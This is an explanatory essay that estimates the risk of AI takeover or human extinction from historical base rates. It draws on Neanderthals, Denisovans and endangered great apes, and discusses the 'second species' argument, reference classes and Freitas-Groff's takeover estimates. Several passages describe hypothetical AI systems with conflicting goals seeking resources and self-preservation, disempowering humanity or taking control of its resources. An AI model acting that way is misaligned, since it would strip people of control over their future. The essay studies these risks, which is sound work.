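# Estimating AI risk from what happened to other species that met Homo sapiens

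## The comparison between AI and Homo sapiens, and what a base rate is

Homo sapiens, the species all living people belong to, evolved in Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, when other human species were living in Africa, Europe and Asia. As Homo sapiens spread across the world, those species disappeared, and so did many of the largest land animals, including the mammoths of Siberia and the giant kangaroos of Australia. The great apes, humanity's closest living relatives, survive, but their numbers and remaining forest depend largely on what people decide.

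Some writers on artificial intelligence take this history as a warning that if AI systems become more intelligent than people, people could become endangered like gorillas or extinct like Neanderthals. The comparison is usually informal, but it can also be made statistically, by counting how often species declined or died out after a more capable one arrived and using that frequency as a first estimate of the risk AI poses to people. The estimate depends heavily on what is counted.

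### The second species argument

The informal version is usually called the "second species" argument, a name that comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Ngo writes that human intelligence lets people run complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. He argues that AIs will eventually become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control. If they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

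AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the reasoning into premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity or its long-term prospects). Slightly compressed, they run:

1. People dominate other species, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because people have superior cognitive abilities.
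2. If another "species" surpasses people in those abilities, the future will no longer be in human hands, and most of what would have made it worthwhile will be lost.
3. AI will be that species.

AI progress has supported premise 3 more than the other premises. Once computers can do a task at all, they rarely stop improving at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

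The argument depends on Premise 2 more than it seems to. A stronger party doesn't automatically harm a weaker one, so the argument needs a reason to expect that the stronger one will want something different. Ngo's reason is that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and that those goals have a significant chance of conflicting with human ones unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The animal record contains a rough parallel. People rarely set out to exterminate a species, but they wanted its meat or land and paid little attention to what became of it.

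The best-known statements of the argument are very short. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas, and infers that the fate of humanity would likewise depend on what a superintelligent machine did. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell named this worry the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, drawn from the book, describes chimpanzees as surviving "only because we deign to allow it". He explained the gorilla problem again to a general audience in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the shortest version in *Gentleness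 and the artificial Other* (2024), where he concludes "That's scary" from the single premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans.

These writers don't all have the same bad outcome in mind. Gorillas are alive but have lost any say in their own future, so Bostrom's gorilla comparison and Russell's gorilla problem are both about control. But Bostrom has also invoked the Neanderthals, who are extinct. In a 2015 remark that AI Impacts quotes, he asked why neither they nor the chimpanzees had "flicked the off switch to humanity". The difference hardly matters for a warning, but it matters a great deal when counting cases, because gorillas count as survivors if the question is extinction but not if it is control.

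### Where the analogy is weak

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the chimpanzee version of the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". His first reason is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. Among animals in general, greater intelligence doesn't seem to bring dominance. The pattern rests on one species, Homo sapiens, and anyone who generalises from it has to explain why the other species don't count.

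Culture might explain it. People pool and store what they learn across millions of individuals and many generations, and Carlsmith notes that in many places a person alone, with no help or education, would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. If so, individual brainpower is the wrong thing to compare, and that changes which animals make a fair comparison. This is little reassurance about AI, since AI systems can also form groups and build technology, as Carlsmith points out.

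The comparison also depends on what "more intelligent" means, since a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them. The reply works against Kelly because it shows that one species can dominate another without beating it on every dimension, but it leaves open which dimensions matter. Brock (2026) raises this problem in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. The gorilla gives the listener a picture of helplessness, but someone still has to explain what the machine can accomplish and how that turns into power over people who may oppose it. He's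 right that the picture doesn't explain this, and a base rate doesn't either, because it only records how encounters ended.

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control many aspects of how they build AI. Bostrom similarly says that humanity gets the first move. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people will use this control well enough. But no species in the record had such control over Homo sapiens, so counting how many died out can't show how much it would help.

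### From an analogy to a number

Someone can make the informal argument with only the most striking case, but estimating a probability also requires including the cases where a clever species arrived and little happened.

A **base rate** is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind, used as a starting estimate for a new case. Car insurers use base rates. In an invented example, a 19-year-old asks for a quote, and the company knows nothing else about her. Of the 1,000 drivers of that age it covered last year, 120 made a claim, so it starts from a 12% chance that she will make one. Those 1,000 drivers are the **reference class**, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Each driver is one **trial**, a single case that could have ended well or badly.

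Now suppose she lives in a village, and village drivers of all ages claim only 5% of the time. She belongs to both classes, and their claim rates differ. The insurer can resolve this by looking up 19-year-olds who live in villages, because it has records of many such drivers. We don't have many cases of a species meeting a more intelligent one, so the choice of class remains a matter of judgment, and the estimate depends on that choice.

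In the species version, a trial is one encounter between two parties. The **newcomer** is the species that arrives or emerges with greater abilities, and the **resident** is the species already living there. For most of the record the newcomer is Homo sapiens. In the comparison with AI, people move into the resident's place and AI becomes the newcomer. The residents that come up most often are these:

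- Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, leaving some of their DNA in people alive today.
- Denisovans were relatives of the Neanderthals in Asia, and scientists know them mainly from DNA and a small number of fossils.
- *Homo floresiensis* was a human species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores.
- Megafauna are large animals, usually those with an adult weight above about 44 kg, such as mammoths and ground sloths.
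- The great apes other than humans are the chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, all of them still alive and all endangered.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023), offers two kinds of reason for starting from a count like this despite the analogy's many weaknesses. One comes from research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in a 1993 essay that a forecast from similar past cases, which they called the "outside view", is much more likely to be realistic than a forecast from the details of the case at hand, given equal skill in both. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later reported in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

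His other reason is specific to AI. Many arguments for AI risk are about intelligent agents in general. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, for instance, agents with almost any final goal will seek resources and try to preserve themselves, because both help with nearly everything else. If that is true of intelligence as such, it should also be true of animals, so the animal record can be used to test the theory. This seems like the better of the two reasons, because the forecasting research covers questions whose answers are now known, which let people learn which methods worked. That isn't yet possible for the arrival of superhuman AI.

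The standard complaint about the method is "reference-class tennis", in which each side proposes its favourite class and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results is informative. It at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The classes he collected include asteroids, past inventions, product recalls and what humans did to animals. He concludes that the more weight people give to what humans did to animals, the more they should worry about AI.

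### The choices that set the answer

Five decisions separate the historical record from a percentage.

1. **Which outcome counts as bad.** Extinction is the obvious candidate. But a population can also vanish by interbreeding with a larger one, which is absorption, or survive the way the gorillas have, with its numbers and habitat in someone else's hands.
2. **Which residents to include.** Extinct human species were the most like people, and there are very few of them. Large animals supply far more cases and a looser resemblance.
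3. **Which newcomers to include.** A count of Homo sapiens alone treats the human case as typical of intelligent species. If chimpanzees and other clever animals also count as newcomers, Carlsmith's mice enter the arithmetic and pull the rate down.
4. **Which estimator to use.** Three losses in three encounters give a raw frequency of 100%, and no sensible person would conclude from three cases that a fourth is certain. Statisticians have several formulas for small samples, and with so few trials the formulas disagree.
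5. **Which timescale to apply.** A rate per encounter contains no dates. Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped for thousands of years, and to get a risk for the next decade one has to decide how fast an encounter with AI would run by comparison.

Laplace's rule, a formula for small samples, adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary survival to the count. Its result depends on which species count as trials and which count as losses. If the trials are Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, and all three count as lost, the rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. If the trials are the roughly eighteen known species of the genus *Homo*, and only the Neanderthals count as lost because of Homo sapiens, it gives (1 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 10%.

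In 2021, Carlsmith used a chain of premises, rather than a count of species, to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A year later, he raised the estimate to above 10%. The two ways of counting extinct humans start from the same fossils, but their results differ by more than his two estimates do.

Freitas-Groff wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody before him had tried to collect reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. He called the work rough and non-academic, and asked readers to treat its figures as a start to the conversation. He had no strong view about whether the record of other species would overstate or understate the danger from AI. He leaned slightly towards understate, because he thought absolute intelligence probably matters as well as the gap between the two parties, especially if AI systems can improve themselves.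 But he also noted, as Carlsmith did, that the record might overstate the danger because humans may get to design the AI systems.

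## What counts as a bad outcome for the species that was there first

People cite both Neanderthals and gorillas as warnings about AI, though only Neanderthals are extinct. Anyone counting cases has to decide which ones are losses, and that depends on which of three outcomes they mean.

- **Extinction** is the death of the last member of a species. For people facing AI, it would mean that no human being was left alive.
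- **Absorption** is the end of a separate population through interbreeding, with part of its DNA surviving in another. People can't interbreed with software, so this has no exact counterpart. The nearest thing would be for people to merge with machines, through brain implants or by copying minds into computers, until nobody lived as an ordinary human any more.
- **Loss of control** means that a species survives, but its numbers and habitat depend on another species' choices. In the human version people are still alive, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems settle how many of them there are and how much land and energy they get.

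Extinction and absorption can overlap. Neanderthals died out, but some of their DNA survives in people today, so they fit both definitions and anyone counting outcomes has to pick one. AI adds another difficulty, because a merger might not be bad at all. That would depend on whether people chose it freely and how much of human life carried over, and fossils provide no evidence about either.

Writers on AI risk mostly worry about existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but never again decide their own future. The animal cases can't show that a loss of control is permanent. People took over much of the apes' habitat quite recently, for example, and could still give some of it back.

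### The seven living great apes

Apart from humans, there are seven living great apes: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, two species of gorilla and three of orangutan. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes the chimpanzee and the bonobo as Endangered on its Red List, and the other five as Critically Endangered, the most severe category for a species that still lives in the wild.

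Most of the population figures are rough, because researchers have to estimate numbers without seeing most of the apes. For *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, Hadi, Siregar and colleagues sent teams to walk 208 lines, most of them about a kilometre long, through the forests of northern Sumatra between 2021 and 2023. The teams counted the nests that orangutans build to sleep in. The researchers converted the nest count into a number of orangutans by assuming that a nest-building orangutan makes 1.8 nests a day and that a nest takes between 143 and 285 days to decay, depending on the forest. Any error in the decay time causes an error in the population estimate.

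Figures for the other species are less precise. State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* gives only a minimum for bonobos, because researchers have surveyed just 30% of their historic range. Taipei Times (2018) reported estimates of 75,000 to 100,000 for the Bornean orangutan, a wide range because nobody knew how many lived in plantations and burned forest. Maisels, Bergl and Williamson (2018), in *Gorilla gorilla (amended version of 2016 assessment)*, put the western gorilla at a few hundred thousand, and Gizmodo reported a study that raised the estimate for its main subspecies from about 250,000 to about 360,000. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) puts the two eastern gorilla subspecies at under 7,000 for Grauer's gorilla and just over 1,000 for the mountain gorilla.

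| Species | Estimated number in the wild | IUCN status | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Probably a few hundred thousand | Endangered | Falling |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000–20,000 | Endangered | Falling overall, stable in its largest stronghold |
| Western gorilla | About 360,000 | Critically Endangered | Falling |
| Eastern gorilla | About 8,000 at most | Critically Endangered | Grauer's down about 60% in 20 years, mountain gorilla rising |
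| Bornean orangutan | 75,000–100,000 (2018) | Critically Endangered | Down 60% between 1950 and the mid-2010s |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | Critically Endangered | Down 19.5% since 2011 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | Critically Endangered | No reliable trend |

The declines are fast for animals that breed so slowly. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*, a gorilla charity's summary of a report by the two conservation bodies, records that every great ape subspecies except the mountain gorilla was declining, more than half of them by over 4% a year. At 4% a year, a population halves in about 17 years. The Sumatran orangutan's slower decline of 1.8% a year would halve its population in about 38 years.

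The same 2018 report, written for CITES, the treaty on international trade in wildlife, attributes the decline to habitat loss, poaching, disease and illegal trade. On Sumatra, Hadi and colleagues found that forest loss explained 76% of the variation in how orangutan populations had changed. Some populations shrank much more than forest loss predicted, which suggests that people were also killing them. Capturing an infant for the pet trade almost always means killing its mother, and orangutans reproduce too slowly to replace her easily.

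Human activity also matters more than ecology in determining where great apes still live, according to a study led by Isabel Ordaz-Németh of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and reported in Lab Manager. Some rainforest that would suit them has few apes or none because of what people do there.

Protection can help a threatened species recover. The mountain gorilla population fell below 620 in the 1980s. Governments and charities then spent decades guarding the parks, treating sick animals and co-operating across the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the censuses of 2015 and 2018 put the total at 1,063. IUCN moved the subspecies from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018. According to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), preliminary results from a new census show further growth,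 which a Ugandan wildlife official credits partly to giving nearby communities a share of gorilla tourism revenue. But ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) reported that the gorillas' forest isn't growing with their population. The gorillas also still catch diseases from people, presumably including tourists.

Bonobos are a less dramatic example. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Endangered Bonobo Population Stable in Congo* credits park rangers with keeping numbers steady in Salonga National Park, where 8,000 to 18,000 adults live.

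### Scoring the apes

If a bad outcome means extinction or absorption, it happened in none of the 7 cases. If it means loss of control, it arguably happened in all 7. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/9 (about 11%) under either of the first two definitions and 8/9 (about 89%) under the third, even though the animals and the newcomer are the same.

The zero is less informative than it seems, because a list of living species would show no extinctions however many ape species people had wiped out. A fair extinction rate must also count the relatives that died out, and the closest of those are the extinct human species.

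The encounters are still going on. The Tapanuli orangutan lives in one small part of Sumatra, and Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* reports that landslides after a cyclone in November 2025 killed an estimated 58 of them. Subtracting those from the earlier survey's total of 716 would leave about 660. An older estimate was 767, but Mongabay (2026) cautions against treating the difference between 767 and 716 as a decline, because the newer survey covered the ground differently. Still, Hadi and colleagues write that a species of 716 has no buffer against additional deaths. If it died out, the score would become 1 of 7.

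The 7 of 7 figure can also be challenged because "loss" implies that the apes once had control, and they never controlled more than their own range. Food, rainfall, leopards and disease determined how many chimpanzees a forest could hold, and chimpanzees had no control over these. On this view, people only replaced one set of outside forces with another. If so, the apes are a poor model of what humanity could lose, since people pass laws and plan decades ahead.

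This objection seems to apply more to the name than to the category. Drought can kill apes too, but people have competing uses for the forest and can decide whether to clear it for a plantation or leave it standing. The apes also lost some control over their lives, though not much by human standards. A group of gorillas can no longer choose where in its range to feed and sleep once the range is a mine or a field. Humans have much more control to lose, so if anything the ape cases understate how bad the same outcome would be for us.

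A bigger problem is that the definition is too easy to meet. If "depends on another species' choices" means only that people could wipe the apes out if they tried, almost every large land animal qualifies, and the score measures human power more than harm to the apes. Western gorillas range over more than 700,000 square kilometres, and most have no ranger or vet looking after them.

A stricter test is whether a species would collapse if people stopped protecting it. IUCN's Green Status assessment of the eastern gorilla used something close to this, comparing the gorillas' likely future with and without conservation. According to Senckenberg, it concluded that without conservation Grauer's gorillas would probably decline rapidly and the mountain gorilla's gains could quickly reverse. By this test the eastern gorilla clearly counts as a bad outcome, and the Tapanuli orangutan very probably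 does. Conservation mostly protects both from other people. If no other species counts, the score is 2 of 7 and Laplace's rule gives 33%.

A third test, between those two, is whether human choices are now the largest influence on how many apes there are. Ordaz-Németh's finding suggests that they are for great apes generally, so 7 of 7 is defensible under this test. But the test counts the mountain gorilla's recovery as loss of control, just as it does the decline of Grauer's gorilla, because people were responsible for both.

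### The share of resources a newcomer takes

A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a species that lost a tenth of its range from one that lost nearly all of it. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a second measure, the share of available resources that a newcomer ends up with. He calls the AI version "takeover" and uses the human share of the planet as a starting point for estimating it.

His figures for people's share vary widely depending on what he divides by. People have modified 14.6% of the world's land and use about 50% of it. People and their domesticated animals make up 4% of the total weight of living animals and 0.016% of the weight of all living things. He notes that if land use kept growing as it has, the share of land used would eventually reach 100%.

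These shares depend heavily on what they are measured against. The 50% is usually quoted for habitable land, which excludes deserts and ice. The 4% is small mainly because insects, fish and other sea creatures weigh so much. Among mammals alone, people and their livestock account for well over nine-tenths of the weight, so people can look like a minor presence or an overwhelming one depending on which animals are included.

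He wants to measure exclusion, meaning the share of what other species had that the newcomer has taken. Land use is only a loose guide to that, since some animals do well on farmland, and the weight of the world's cattle is a poor measure of what gorillas have lost. He also includes a figure for wildlife, an average population decline of 69% since 1970, which seems more relevant because it measures what happened to the species that were there first.

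Freitas-Groff then divides many of these figures by the number of great ape or primate species, on the grounds that the other species took almost nothing. When he combines the results with reference classes unrelated to animals, such as past inventions, his average estimates are that AI would control 16–26% of the resources people now have. His averages for the chance of human extinction by 2070 run from 0.03% to 4%. The first range is a share and the second a probability, but he expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall somewhere between them. Counting only extinction would leave out permanent disempowerment, while counting every takeover would include cases in which AI controls a great deal but people are still better off.

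For the same reason, he doesn't treat a 20% share as a 20% loss of human freedom. When a reader asked whether the result should make people worry about losing autonomy, he answered that the share measures how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. People keep their autonomy if they decide what the systems do. This can happen with governments, another of his reference classes. The American government spends a large part of the national income, and voters still have some influence over how it is spent.

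Whether a large AI share of land or biomass amounts to loss of human control depends on whether the AI systems do what people want, which the share doesn't measure. Gorillas can't instruct the humans who took their land, so for them losing land also meant losing control. Freitas-Groff's rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future, which he described as a sort of midpoint between his extinction and takeover estimates.

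### Whether extinction is always a catastrophe

In a comment on the report, Vasco Grilo questioned whether extinction is necessarily a catastrophe. He thinks of existential risk as the risk of a major reduction in the expected value of the future, counting everyone's welfare equally whatever their species. People have contributed to the extinction of many species, in his view without creating any meaningful existential risk. He suggested that this record would imply a negligible existential risk even if AI became the most powerful entity on Earth and caused human extinction. He added that more intelligent beings tend to be better able to improve the world, so AI might do better than people have.

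The argument follows from its premises, but they are demanding. Grilo holds that only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter. On that view, a world of AI systems that felt nothing, and looked after nothing that did, would have no value, and nobody knows whether AI systems can feel. The record he relies on is also harder to interpret than he allows. An impartial sum of welfare has to include livestock, which now outweigh wild mammals many times over, and it's far from obvious that the rise of Homo sapiens was good overall once factory farming is counted. Many people would also regard the death of everyone alive as a catastrophe, even if a very good future followed.

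None of this changes the count, because extinction is a bad outcome for a species whatever replaces it. Grilo's objection applies when someone treats the resulting percentage as the probability of an existential catastrophe. That step also requires a view about what the successor would be like.

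## Which extinct humans met Homo sapiens and why they disappeared

An extinct human species belongs in the count only if it met *Homo sapiens*. We also have to judge what ended the species, and whether it died out or was absorbed into *Homo sapiens*. The evidence is fairly good for Neanderthals and thin for Denisovans, and nobody has yet shown that *Homo floresiensis* met *Homo sapiens*.

### How long Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped

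Neanderthals certainly met Homo sapiens, because the two had children together. According to *A global map for introgressed structural variation and selection in humans*, many people of non-African descent inherited 1–4% of their DNA from extinct humans such as Neanderthals and Denisovans. Papuans inherited more.

The length of the overlap is harder to establish. In 2014 Tom Higham of the University of Oxford and his colleagues dated material from 40 sites between Spain and Russia. They concluded that Neanderthals had disappeared from Europe by about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with Homo sapiens for 2,600 to 5,400 years. In 2022 Igor Djakovic of Leiden University and two colleagues estimated a shorter overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years for France and northern Spain alone. Their statistical method allows for the likelihood that archaeologists haven't found the first or last member of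 a population.

Newer finds have moved the start of the overlap back. Homo sapiens bones from a cave at Ranis in Germany are up to about 47,500 years old, and *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the overlap in that region to around 47,000 years ago. If the last Neanderthals died about 40,000 years ago, the two species shared the continent for roughly 7,000 years. A child's tooth from Mandrin cave in southern France suggests that Homo sapiens also visited about 54,000 years ago, after which Neanderthals came back to the cave. The end of the overlap is uncertain too, and *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* treats the date of the Neanderthals' extinction in Spain and Portugal as unsettled.

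Neanderthals and Homo sapiens both lived in Europe, but they may not have met in every part of it. In Belgium, where Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found many of the Neanderthals they studied, radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two species never overlapped. In Italy, according to *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio*, Neanderthals lasted until about 43,000 years ago in the south and Homo sapiens arrived in the country 44,000 to 43,000 years ago, with little or no overlap between them. But at Arcy-sur-Cure in France, one archaeological layer held both a Neanderthal and a bone that researchers attribute to Homo sapiens. The two species therefore probably met in many short, local encounters spread over several thousand years.

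### Interbreeding that went mostly one way

The lineages of Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had mixed long before this. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on Neanderthal origins, uses the genome as a whole to date their split to 825,000 to 694,000 years ago. Mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from mothers, gives a date of 495,000 to 387,000 years ago, and the Y chromosome, which is inherited from fathers, gives 433,000 to 346,000. These dates should be about the same if the lineages had separated once and never met again. People from the lineage leading to Homo sapiens probably joined the Neanderthals' ancestors after the split and contributed the later mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosome, along with about 5% of the genome.

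Liming Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of mixing happened roughly 250,000 to 200,000 years ago and again 120,000 to 100,000 years ago. They also estimated that there were about 20% fewer Neanderthals than geneticists had thought, because some of the genetic variety that had suggested a larger population came from Homo sapiens.

The Neanderthal DNA in living people comes from a later period. In 2024, a team led by Leonardo Iasi dated the interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, and a team led by Arev Sümer dated it to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. This kind of dating works because each generation breaks inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces, so longer stretches mean a more recent ancestor.

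Bossoms Mesa and colleagues applied the same principle to Neanderthals, looking for DNA from recent Homo sapiens ancestors. They recovered genetic data from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, all from about the last 12,000 years before the species disappeared. Recent mixing should have left several stretches longer than one centimorgan (a unit of genetic distance), but the longest candidate they found was 0.41 centimorgans. Counting earlier work, geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals less than 50,000 years old, and none has a recent Homo sapiens ancestor. By contrast, all 13 Homo sapiens genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

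Nobody knows why the gene flow was so lopsided. The children of mixed couples may mostly have grown up in Homo sapiens groups or fared better there. Another possible reason is that Neanderthals were still widespread, so mixing at the edge of their range would have affected only a few local groups, whereas later Homo sapiens all descended from the population that had mixed early on.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

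Of the proposed explanations, competition best fits the second species argument. Axel Timmermann, a climate physicist at Pusan National University, tested it in 2020 with a computer model in which Neanderthals and Homo sapiens spread across a map of Africa and Eurasia while climate and vegetation changed. He varied how good each species was at getting food, how much they interbred and how strongly climate affected them. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared at the right time and place only when he made Homo sapiens considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate swings and interbreeding made little difference.

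This is decent evidence against the alternatives he tested, but weaker evidence for the advantage, because he put it into the model by hand and adjusted it until the result matched the record. Another model with a different mechanism matches the record just as well.

In 2017, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman built a model in which neither Neanderthals nor Homo sapiens had an advantage. Small bands of both species die out at random and other bands take their places, regardless of species, while a few new Homo sapiens bands keep arriving from Africa. Even a low rate of migration is enough for Homo sapiens eventually to replace the Neanderthals. Each band that dies out gives the migrants another chance to take its place, while few or no Neanderthals migrate to Africa and do the same there.

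If Kolodny and Feldman are right, the Neanderthals lost to a larger reservoir of people and their fate says very little about intelligence. It would still be a case of a newcomer replacing a resident. But anyone using it to estimate the risk from AI should then compare numbers and rates of spread, which is a different comparison from the one Bostrom and Russell had in mind. (Whether Neanderthals were less intelligent at all is a separate dispute.)

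A third explanation is that there were too few Neanderthals to survive. In 2019, Krist Vaesen of Eindhoven University of Technology and his colleagues simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years, with no Homo sapiens present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. When they added the difficulty of finding mates at low numbers, populations of up to 1,000 could die out. When they also added random variation in births, deaths and sex ratio, populations of every size could die out.

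The genomes that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published in 2026 count against the idea that genetic decline helped drive Neanderthals extinct. They compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations, which tend to build up in species nearing extinction, and found no significant increase. Their best-preserved individual, a woman who lived at Goyet in Belgium about 45,000 years ago, showed no sign that her parents were close relatives, unlike two Neanderthals from the Altai mountains of Siberia. Neanderthals were still much less genetically diverse than people today, but their diversity wasn't declining in northwestern Europe.

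The remaining explanation is bad luck in small groups, which DNA of this kind can't rule out. But Neanderthals had lived in small numbers for most of 400,000 years. If small numbers could end them within 10,000 years, it's odd that this happened just after Homo sapiens arrived. Perhaps the groups had survived by exchanging members, and Homo sapiens cut them off from one another by settling between them. This seems quite plausible, but it makes Homo sapiens part of the cause again.

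### The climate explanation

Freitas-Groff relied on the fourth explanation, climate, when he discussed extinct humans with a reader. He cited *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020), which concluded that climate change was the primary factor in the extinction of *Homo* species.

They collected 2,754 dated archaeological records for six species and used a climate model to work out the temperature, rainfall and plant growth at each site when people lived there. They then divided each species' history into slices of time. For each slice, they measured the range of climates the species occupied as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of the full range it ever occupied.

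The figure dropped suddenly in the last slice before extinction for *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals. The other three species showed no such drop. Two of them, *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*, probably evolved into later species instead of dying out. The third was Homo sapiens, which was still moving into new climates when the Neanderthals vanished. Raia and colleagues also used the climates each species had favoured in earlier slices to predict how vulnerable it would be to the conditions of its last one. They found that all three extinct species were more vulnerable than Homo sapiens. For Neanderthals, this held even when the researchers used only the climates the species had favoured before Homo sapiens reached Europe.

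The case for climate is weakest for the Neanderthals, who were the least vulnerable of the three extinct species. Their last climates covered a narrow range but were not unusual for them. For *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, the last climates were the most unusual they had ever lived in.

Competition could also explain why Neanderthals came to live in a narrower range of climates, since Homo sapiens might have taken some of the Neanderthals' territory. Raia and colleagues checked for this by drawing the smallest polygon that enclosed all the sites in each slice, and found that the Neanderthals' area hadn't shrunk significantly. But the polygon could have stayed as large even if Homo sapiens had broken the Neanderthals into scattered pockets, because it includes everything between the outermost sites. Raia and colleagues say that competition probably increased the Neanderthals' risk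 of extinction, and they describe Neanderthals as the only extinct species that could have competed directly with Homo sapiens.

Their study also excludes Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, the other two species that matter most to this count. It leaves them out, along with *Homo luzonensis* and *Homo naledi*, because the fossils come from too few places and periods to show how the species' climates changed. So the paper is good evidence that climate ended some human species, mostly ones that Homo sapiens never met, but it's a poor basis for a general claim about the species that Homo sapiens did meet.

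The timing of the Neanderthals' disappearance suggests that Homo sapiens played at least some part in it. They died out in the 7,000 years after Homo sapiens settled nearby. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a median lifespan of about 620,000 years for hominin species (those in the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees), or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the chance of dying out stays constant over time, a typical hominin species has a 0.5–0.8% chance of disappearing in any particular 7,000 years.

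This calculation is crude because extinction risk isn't really constant. The climate also swung sharply in this period, which could have both hurt the Neanderthals and helped Homo sapiens spread. But Neanderthals had survived many earlier swings. Most likely, Homo sapiens drove a small, already strained population to extinction, and climate contributed. If so, the Neanderthals count as a trial in which Homo sapiens played a large part in the extinction.

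### Whether Neanderthals died out or merged

The DNA in living people can't show by itself whether Neanderthals merged into Homo sapiens or mostly died out. If one Neanderthal joined for every 49 Homo sapiens, and everyone left equally many descendants, later generations would carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. That ratio could arise if the whole Neanderthal population merged into a much larger one, or if a few Neanderthals joined and the rest died without surviving children. Natural selection also removed some Neanderthal DNA afterwards, so the original share may have been higher.

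The one-way pattern somewhat favours extinction over merging. If the two populations had been blending everywhere, some late Neanderthals should have had Homo sapiens grandparents or great-grandparents, and none of the 16 did. But a group that had already merged would look like Homo sapiens with recent Neanderthal ancestry, and archaeologists have found four such people. Merged groups may be missing from the Neanderthal sample because researchers don't classify their members as Neanderthals.

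The disappearance is probably best described as extinction with limited absorption into Homo sapiens. Someone who gives more weight to the surviving DNA can reasonably call it absorption, and that choice alone can change the clearest case of loss in the record to a case of no loss.

### Denisovans

Denisovans also left DNA in living people, so they certainly met Homo sapiens. *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function* puts the Denisovan share of Papuans' DNA at up to about 5% and dates the interbreeding to roughly 54,000 to 44,000 years ago.

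Homo sapiens must have met at least two Denisovan populations that had long been separated. *Jomon genomics reveal cold adaptation in Upper Paleolithic hunter-gatherers of eastern Eurasia* reports that the Jomon, an ancient people of Japan, and mainland East Asians shared Denisovan DNA resembling the genome from Denisova Cave in Siberia. Most of the Denisovan DNA in Papuans comes from a different Denisovan branch.

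How long Denisovans and Homo sapiens lived near each other is much less certain, because few late Denisovan fossils have been found. Neanderthals, Denisovans and Homo sapiens all used Denisova Cave, but the sediment DNA described in *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* gives no evidence that Homo sapiens met the other two there. The Homo sapiens DNA comes mainly from sediment about 25,000 to 20,000 years old, and the samples containing it had no significant trace of the other two.

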